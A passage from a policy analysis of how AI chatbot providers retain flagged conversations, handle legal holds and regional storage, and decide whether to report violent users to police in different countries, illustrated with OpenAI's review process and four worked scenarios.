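| Flagged conversations that a reviewer clears | No extra copy; the rules above apply | Most flags are false | Nobody can recheck the text once the user deletes it |
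| Flagged conversations that lead to a suspension or a discussion about calling the police | One year, with the login records | Time for an appeal, a police inquiry or a second look | A store of alarming text that thieves, spies and courts will want |
| Record of the decision to report or not | Three years | Lawsuits and checks on accuracy | Evidence against the company |
| IP addresses and login times | 90 days; 180 in India | Detecting stolen accounts and answering police requests | Little help with older crimes |
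| Name, email address and billing | Life of the account and 30 days; billing for as long as tax law requires | Running the service | Someone who left can still be traced through a payment |

The rule for cleared flags matters most for privacy. In the illustrative example of a service with 900 million users, software wrongly flagged about 90,000 people for every 81 it flagged correctly. If that happened every three months, a company that kept all flagged conversations for two years would build up about 720,000 false flags alongside 650 correct ones. Keeping only the conversations that a reviewer took seriously would make the archive much smaller. It would also make a reviewer's mistake harder to discover, which is a real loss if the person later kills someone.

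Keeping conversations for one year in serious cases would have covered the eight months between the Tumbler Ridge suspension and the killings. It matches how long American companies must preserve child abuse material they have reported. Canadian law also requires a company that uses personal information to make a decision about someone to keep it long enough for that person to see it. For example, a user whose account was closed in January should be able to obtain the text in March and explain that it was fiction. If someone plans a crime for more than a year, the earliest conversations will be deleted, and no fixed period avoids that problem entirely.

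The company should keep its record of a disclosure decision longer than the conversation itself. The record would give the date, the facts the reviewer relied on, the rule applied, who decided, whom the company told and what the police found, and would quote a few sentences of the conversation only if the decision depended on them. Keeping it for three years would cover the time people usually have to sue over an injury, which is generally two years in California and British Columbia and three in England, though children often have longer. When the company deletes the conversation, it should also delete its safety scores and keep only the decision record.

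Without this record, the company could not compare the users it reported with those it did not. A cautious lawyer may object to keeping it because a grieving family's lawyer would demand it first. But a company that made a careful decision would also want to produce it.

The 90-day period for IP addresses is based on how soon internet providers in many countries delete the matching customer records. People whose accounts have been hijacked also need the login records, so the schedule requires a copy to be kept with each serious flagged conversation.

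### Legal holds

A legal hold, which is a lawyer's instruction to stop deleting data, can override every period in the schedule. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. Without such controls, a company that receives a demand for a few accounts may have to stop deletion for every account.

A sound rule would require each hold to name the case, the accounts or types of data, the dates and the region. The company would keep the held data in a separate store that only a few lawyers and security staff could open, as OpenAI arranged in 2025, and nobody could use it for training, advertising or new safety scans. The legal team would have to renew the hold every 90 days, the length of an American preservation request, and the company would erase the data within 30 days of the hold ending. The company would also tell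 users that their deletions were not taking effect, unless a court forbade it from doing so.

Renewing a legal hold takes lawyers' time, and missing a renewal deadline could lead to lost evidence and penalties. When a hold expires, the system should therefore alert a senior lawyer before deleting any data. Keeping data too long is a much easier mistake to make, because a hold that nobody reviews can last for years unnoticed.

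Users should be able to ask for a hold as well. Article 18 of the GDPR lets people require a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim. Someone the police have visited because of a chatbot conversation may want the full text more than the prosecutor does, and should not lose it because the standard period ran out. Companies could offer this everywhere at little cost.

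### Separate storage by region

A company that stores data by region can set a different deletion schedule for each region. It could keep Indian login records for 180 days and delete French ones after 90, and an American legal hold could pause deletion in the United States without affecting data in Europe. Part of this structure already exists, since Google provides Gemini through an Irish company in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and through its American company elsewhere.

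Storing European data separately would not put it beyond the reach of American courts, but separate storage would help the provider delete the data on time and so have less to produce. Stronger separation, in which a European company holds the encryption keys and the American parent cannot instruct it, might put the data out of reach. It would also stop reviewers in California from reading an urgent threat from Lyon, so the provider would need reviewers in Europe at night and at weekends.

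A company can separate data by which country's law applies without storing the data in that country, within reach of its police. It can keep Indian logs in Singapore, for example, if it can produce them when the authorities ask. CERT-In's guidance on the 2022 directions accepts this. Russia's and Vietnam's local-storage laws give companies less choice about where to store data.

The company also has to decide which region a person belongs to. The October 2025 agreement excluded conversations "originating from" Europe, a phrase that seems to refer to where the user was at the time. If a woman from Lyon used ChatGPT on holiday in New York and deleted the chat when she got home, OpenAI may therefore still have it in its locked store. Her contract was with OpenAI's Irish company throughout, and the GDPR covers that company's processing wherever its customers are. Sorting users by contract would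 protect her better, but users could then choose a lenient region by giving a false address.

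## How a flagged conversation should be escalated across countries

A company that sorts its users by region to set deletion periods can use the same sorting to decide which police to warn. It also has to decide whether to use one test worldwide for reporting users or a separate test for each country. This section starts with OpenAI's practice because OpenAI has published more about its procedure than its competitors have.

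### What OpenAI does now

In April 2026 the company described four stages in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of OpenAI's rules or pass the case on.
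3. Investigators look more deeply into a small number of cases and rate the overall risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others.

OpenAI has not published the structured criteria. It lets users appeal a ban but describes no way to appeal a referral, which a user may never hear about. Its 2025 account of the process was simpler. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, a reviewer who decided someone was an imminent threat to others could report them to the police.

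In a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had revised its reporting criteria with outside experts "several months ago". A user no longer has to mention a target, means and timing to be reported. She added that OpenAI would now report the Tumbler Ridge account it had closed in June 2025.

If OpenAI relaxed the criteria in late 2025, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already closed for violence, including this one, before the killings in February. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would review old flags and report to the RCMP any that met the new standard. The company did not confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

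O'Leary also disclosed that the killer had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the killer's name became public.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter.

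OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, summarises one about a farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The police accused him of discussing plans with ChatGPT, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. These dates put the arrest at about 20 June, so the referral probably came before the quarter that OpenAI was describing.

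The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referral counts by country.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish the grounds on which they may disclose data but do not describe the stages of a review. Anthropic evidently has a similar procedure, since its human reviewers read the Florida woman's threat against a sheriff's office before the company reported her.

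### One test for everyone, or one for each country

If a company used one test everywhere, users in Nairobi and Lyon would know that the same words lead to the same result, and reviewers would have only one rule to learn. A potential victim in Brazil would get the same protection as one in British Columbia.

A single test for all countries also makes it easier for a company to resist pressure from governments. If one government asks it to report more people, the company can refuse because it applies the same rule everywhere. Once it adjusts the rule for one government, others can ask for their own version. O'Leary promised to develop OpenAI's criteria in light of "the Canadian context". Canada has independent courts and had just suffered a massacre, but a much harsher government could cite that promise when asking for criteria suited to its own context.

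However, if a government gets a provider to change its worldwide test for reporting threats, the change affects users in every country. The largest providers are American, and if Washington persuaded one of them to report vaguer threats, that company would start reporting people in Lyon on the same basis.

One argument for country-specific rules is that legal duties differ. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act may require a company to report on suspicion alone, while American law never requires a report for a threat of violence. A company that uses the same test everywhere must either break the stricter law or apply its standard to people who live elsewhere.

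They can also point to what happens after a report. Let p be the chance that a reported user would otherwise attack someone, b the harm that a correct report prevents, and h the harm that a mistaken report does. Reporting then does more good than harm if

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (b + h).

If a mistaken report does a hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents, because officers only talk briefly with the user and leave, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of attacking. If the local police beat suspects and courts jail them for years, a mistaken report might do a quarter of the harm that a correct one prevents, and the company should report only above 20 per cent. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out the harm abusive police do to someone who really was planning an attack, which would raise the second threshold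 further.

A company could not apply the formula directly, because no reviewer can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent one. But the formula does show that a test suited to Denmark could do serious harm in a dictatorship.

The best approach is to judge how dangerous a user is by the same test everywhere, and to decide country by country whom to tell, what data to share and when to give notice. A local law could lower the threshold only if it dealt with threats to life or safety, as Article 18 does. The company could also decline to report to police who would probably abuse the information. This takes more work than applying a single rule, but with two referrals a day, a large company can have someone who knows the country check each one.

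### Should the law require a published policy?

New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed a legal framework, which the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* summarises. Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the authorities after human review. They would decide for themselves how to handle content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and they could direct people in crisis to 988, the American crisis line.

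The central requirement is for a company to have, publish and follow a violence escalation policy. It would have no general duty to monitor users, and its compliance would depend on whether it carried out the policy in good faith. Canada's Bill C-34 would require less, because an operator would not need any criteria for notifying the police.

A company that must follow its own policy has a reason to keep it vague. A regulator could reduce that incentive by specifying what the policy must contain, such as who decides and which facts count. The word "specific" is also a problem, because a strict reading would restore the requirement for a stated target, means and timing, which OpenAI has dropped.

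Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, also preferred openness about companies' practices to a reporting duty. Christakis takes a similar position in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and objects that the criteria, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. The study makes nineteen recommendations to providers, courts, regulators and legislators in Europe and America. They assume that existing law needs targeted changes rather than replacement, and that users need both sound policies and protective technical design. Christakis counts a company's management decisions as part of policy, which is useful for escalation because statutes leave most of the steps unsettled.

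Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed having outside Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police when they met, according to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Canadian experts would know local slang and local services. But they would see private conversations before anyone had found a danger, and if the government chose the experts, the arrangement would come close to disclosure to the state. OpenAI could get much of the benefit by having the experts train its reviewers and advise on excerpts with names removed.

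### From flag to report

The pipeline below assumes that the company can read its users' conversations. The last column shows whether each step rests mainly on law, evidence or judgment.

| Step | Rule | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The user appears to intend to kill or seriously injure someone and has taken or planned a concrete step towards it | Judgment, within legal limits; in the EU, law may require a lower threshold |
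| Human review | Two trained people read the conversation before any report | Evidence that software and individual readers make mistakes; EU law on automated decisions |
| Locating the user | The company looks up the location only after a reviewer finds a danger | Judgment on timing; law on which country's authority is responsible |
| Recipient | Police for danger to others, support for danger to the user, nobody if a report would do more harm | Law on which police the company may contact; judgment on the rest |
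| Data | The relevant messages and replies, with the details needed to find the person | Law |
| Record | Facts, reasons, recipient and legal ground for each transfer | Law in the EU; judgment elsewhere |
| Notice | The company tells the user within 90 days, unless this would endanger someone or a law or court forbids it | Law in Canada, which can require it sooner; mostly judgment elsewhere |
| Audit | An outsider checks a sample of reported and unreported cases every year | Judgment |

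#### Deciding whether someone is dangerous

A concrete step could be getting a weapon for the attack, watching a building or choosing a day. Naming a target is not enough by itself, because angry people often name their boss or former partner. The person need not have chosen a date, because someone with a rifle and a grievance can do that within hours.

The threshold is easier to meet than the eight conditions Cheon and colleagues propose, at least for a user who is still looking for a weapon. The Strasbourg man would probably have met it, so officers would be sent to some people who are ill and have no means of attack. A novelist should not meet it unless the reviewer has reason to think the novel is a disguise.

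Some users who fall below the threshold are still a concern. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause the account if this happens several times. Ending a chat may interrupt an obsession, but it may also cut off a lonely person who was about to accept help, so the last message should direct them to a human service. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that a contractor already providing crisis support for both companies is developing a tool in New Zealand to direct people with violent extremist tendencies to human and chatbot-based support. The tool was still in development in April, and nobody has shown that it works.

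The first reviewer should not see the user's name, as a precaution against spies on the staff. Reviewers should see the user's country, even though hiding it would make decisions more uniform, because buying a rifle is weaker evidence of danger in Texas than in Lyon. The second reviewer should read the user's language and be familiar with the country. Before deciding, the reviewers should check whether the same person has other accounts.

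If the people reviewing a flagged conversation disagree, a more senior person should decide and sign the reasons. Anyone who overrules the reviewers should also sign their reasons. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled its reviewers. When the threat is against the company itself, as in the Namyangju case, the decision should go to someone who does not work at the threatened office.

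Users should also know whether reviewers are employees or outside contractors. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* found that chatbot companies say too little about what they share with vendors, so users usually cannot tell who may read their conversations.

#### Finding the person and choosing whom to tell

An IP address usually indicates a city or region, and it can be wrong if the user has a virtual private network or a mobile connection. The billing address, the phone number's country code and the conversation can confirm the location. If they conflict, the report should list each location, because officers may go to a stranger's house if it presents a wrong address as certain.

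General chatbots cannot call or text 911 or silently notify a local call centre, according to Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911*, written by a former dispatcher. An employee who dials 911 from San Francisco reaches dispatchers in San Francisco, so a company needs direct numbers for police forces elsewhere. O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police for this purpose.

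The company then has several possible recipients:

- Local police suit a threat to another person, if the law lets the company contact them and the courts there can restrain them.
- The FBI suits cases where American law bars the company from sending the text straight to a foreign force, or where nobody can tell which country the user is in.
- A crisis service suits a user who is a danger only to themselves. The number has to be local: 988 works in the United States and Canada, while France uses 3114.
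- A relative or friend can help if the user has named one in advance.
- Nobody should receive a report if the threshold is not met, or if the likely harm to the user outweighs the danger.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's optional Trusted Contact feature in May 2026 for users who are thinking about suicide, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that someone in crisis may have trouble setting it up. OpenAI also alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and since July these alerts have covered accounts it closes over violence. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers openly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The violence alerts may work better than these self-harm alerts, but a company should not close a case on the assumption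 that a parent knows.

Before alerting a relative, a reviewer has to check that the relative is not the intended victim, because a man who plans to kill his wife may have named her as his trusted contact.

#### What to send and what to do afterwards

The Brazilian farmer's lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his questions without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, misunderstood him or played along with a story. A report to police should therefore include both sides of the relevant passage and any reasons for doubt, for example that the user often writes crime fiction. It should leave out the rest of the user's history, which the company can preserve in case a judge orders its disclosure.

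The company's record of the decision should name the legal ground for each transfer, because a regulator in Dublin and a judge in California will ask about different grounds. After a month, the company should ask the police what they found, since most forces will not volunteer it.

The 90-day limit on delaying notice is a judgment call. Some users will be angry to learn that a company reported them, and a few may be dangerous. But a user who never finds out cannot correct a mistake or complain to a regulator. The police should be able to ask for another 90 days if they give reasons.

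The auditor's sample must include conversations that reviewers decided not to report, because the referrals alone would never reveal a killer whom reviewers had missed. Reviewing old flags, as Solomon said OpenAI had agreed to do, would show how many earlier cases would have met the new criteria. The company should publish the number of reports by country and type of recipient, combining small countries so that nobody can identify a single user. It would be better for a regulator to appoint the auditor, because a company that picks and pays its own may choose a lenient one.

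### Four cases

#### A French user who threatens an official

Suppose a man in Lyon tells ChatGPT on a Wednesday evening that he will stab the prefect, the state's chief representative in the area, at a ceremony on Saturday. He adds that he has bought a knife and walked the route. His messages meet the threshold, but they would not if he had only called the prefect a crook and wished him dead, even though France punishes people for insulting officials.

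The conversation can travel through the United States or go directly to the French police.

| Transfer | Legal ground | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ireland to reviewers at its US parent | Legitimate interest in a safe service; standard contractual clauses, which are model terms that the European Commission has approved for sending data abroad | The conversation may reveal his health or politics, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects |
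| US parent to the FBI | Vital interests under the GDPR; the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act | The disclosure must be necessary |
| FBI to the French police | American law on sharing by the FBI; the 2016 EU–US agreement on protecting data that police exchange | OpenAI no longer controls what happens to the data |
| OpenAI Ireland directly to the French police | Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, if it applies; otherwise vital interests | The Irish company needs the text and staff on duty |

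Sending the conversation to the FBI is easier to justify under the standard contractual clauses than under the GDPR's own exception for emergency transfers, which covers only cases where the person concerned cannot consent. The clauses let a company that has already received the data pass them on when this is necessary to protect anyone's vital interests, without that condition.

If OpenAI Ireland can phone the French police, it is hard to argue that sending the report through Washington is "necessary". Doing so would also not satisfy Article 18.

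The direct route is therefore legally better and probably faster. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* shows that OpenAI Ireland already publishes reports under the Digital Services Act. This reporting does not prove that saved chats count as hosting, because some of the act's reporting rules also apply to search engines and ChatGPT has a search feature. But the vital-interests ground would support a direct report even if Article 18 did not apply.

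If reviewers in California find the threat, the US Stored Communications Act may still bar the American parent company from sending the text to Ireland for the Irish company to give to foreign police. Using reviewers in Europe would avoid most of that problem. Until OpenAI has reviewers there, the parent should tell the FBI at once, and OpenAI Ireland should report whatever it can lawfully obtain to the French police. The two reports may overlap, but with three days left, that would do less harm than reporting late.

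The report should contain the messages about the knife, the route and the ceremony, ChatGPT's replies to them, and his name, phone number and IP address. Leaving out a message about his depression helps the company comply with Article 9, but officers who knew he was ill might approach him more gently.

#### A Canadian user who sets no date

A man in Alberta writes over three weeks that he hates his former colleagues at a meat plant and wants them dead. He has bought a rifle and asks when shifts change at large plants, but he never mentions a date. OpenAI might have closed his account and told nobody under its June 2025 standard. It would report him under the test in the table, and probably under its current standard.

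American law permits this disclosure if the reviewers honestly believe that the user could attack at any time and the police need to know now. Deciding which police force to tell is harder. OpenAI serves Canadians through its American company, and if the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot send the text directly to the RCMP. That is difficult to reconcile with O'Leary's promise of direct contacts with Canadian police. OpenAI may think the act does not apply, or it may plan to give the RCMP only account details and a warning that the FBI is sending a report.

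Canadian privacy law works in the opposite direction, because its exception for reporting crimes to a government institution without notifying the user probably covers only Canadian institutions. A report to the FBI, the recipient American law prefers, would have to rely on the emergency exception, which requires the provider to notify the user in writing without delay, even if the user is armed.

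No company should send the user that letter before the police have reached him. The practical course is to send the text to the FBI, give the RCMP the account details and the FBI's reference number at the same time, and write to the user as soon as the police confirm that it is safe. A regulator might decide that this was not "without delay", but a fine seems very unlikely. Parliament could solve this by letting companies delay the notice when there is a threat to another person.

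If the user is a minor, the provider could also alert a parent. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives the Tumbler Ridge killer's age as 18, so she may have been 17 when OpenAI closed her account. If the alerts that began in July 2026 had existed then, a parent with a linked account would have heard about the closure. Such an alert could supplement a call to the police, but a parent may not believe it or may be afraid to act on it.

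#### A user who "threatens" a ruler

A student in a country that jails people for insulting the president asks a chatbot to improve a poem in which the president drowns, and the software flags it. The reviewers find no intention to kill and no step towards it, so they clear the flag without keeping an extra copy, looking up the student's location or telling anyone. The same reasoning protects the American who wrote "Burn ICE to the ground".

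Now suppose the student writes that he has a pistol and knows the route of Friday's motorcade. The president's life counts as much as anyone else's, and bystanders could die too. But the security police may torture the student and arrest his friends, whether or not he intended an attack.

Information given to the FBI can still reach the foreign government. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies, including the FBI, to warn the intended victim of a planned killing, even a foreigner, with some exceptions. The company could therefore tell the FBI the place, day and nature of the threat but withhold the user's name. American law lets the company decide whether to disclose information in an emergency, so it may send only part of what it has. If the foreign government wanted the name, it could request it under a treaty, and an American judge could examine the request.

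Under this compromise, police who don't have the student's name may arrest dozens of people, and they may fail to stop him. Someone who put more weight on the bystanders would send the name, and neither law nor evidence settles which choice is right.

Lawyers and regional specialists should decide in advance where the company will withhold names, so that the decision isn't left to whoever is on duty. They should base this on evidence about torture, the independence of the courts and laws against criticism. They should also decide by type of case as well as by country, because police who would torture a student over a motorcade may deal properly with a man who is about to kill his wife, and refusing to report any case would leave her unprotected. The policy works only if the company has no staff in the country whom the government could arrest.

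#### An emergency request that nobody has verified

At 3 a.m., a message arrives that appears to come from a county sheriff's office in Ohio. A detective writes that a ChatGPT user has abducted a child and asks for the user's name, address and conversations from the past week.

OpenAI should first preserve the account's data, which discloses nothing. An employee should then call the sheriff's office on its publicly listed number and ask for a supervisor, while a reviewer reads the recent conversations. OpenAI receives only about one emergency request a week, so it can do this every time.

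If the office confirms the request, the company sends only what relates to the abduction. If the office does not answer but the conversations show that a child is in danger, the company can report that on its own initiative to the FBI or to a state police force whose number it has checked. It should not reply to the original message, because the sender may be an impostor. A real detective still gets the information through colleagues.

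The worst situation is an unconfirmed request about an account with nothing alarming in it. The user could be a kidnapper who never mentioned the crime to the chatbot, or a woman whose former husband is posing as a detective to get her new address. The company should refuse for now and keep trying to confirm the request, including by calling the FBI, which may know whether a child is missing. If the detective is genuine, refusing could lead to a death, but a genuine detective can usually find a colleague to confirm the request within minutes.

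If the request turns out to be fake, the company should tell the real sheriff's office and the user straight away. Delaying notice makes sense when it might warn a suspect, but here the user may be in danger, because someone has just pretended to be a police officer to find out where she lives.
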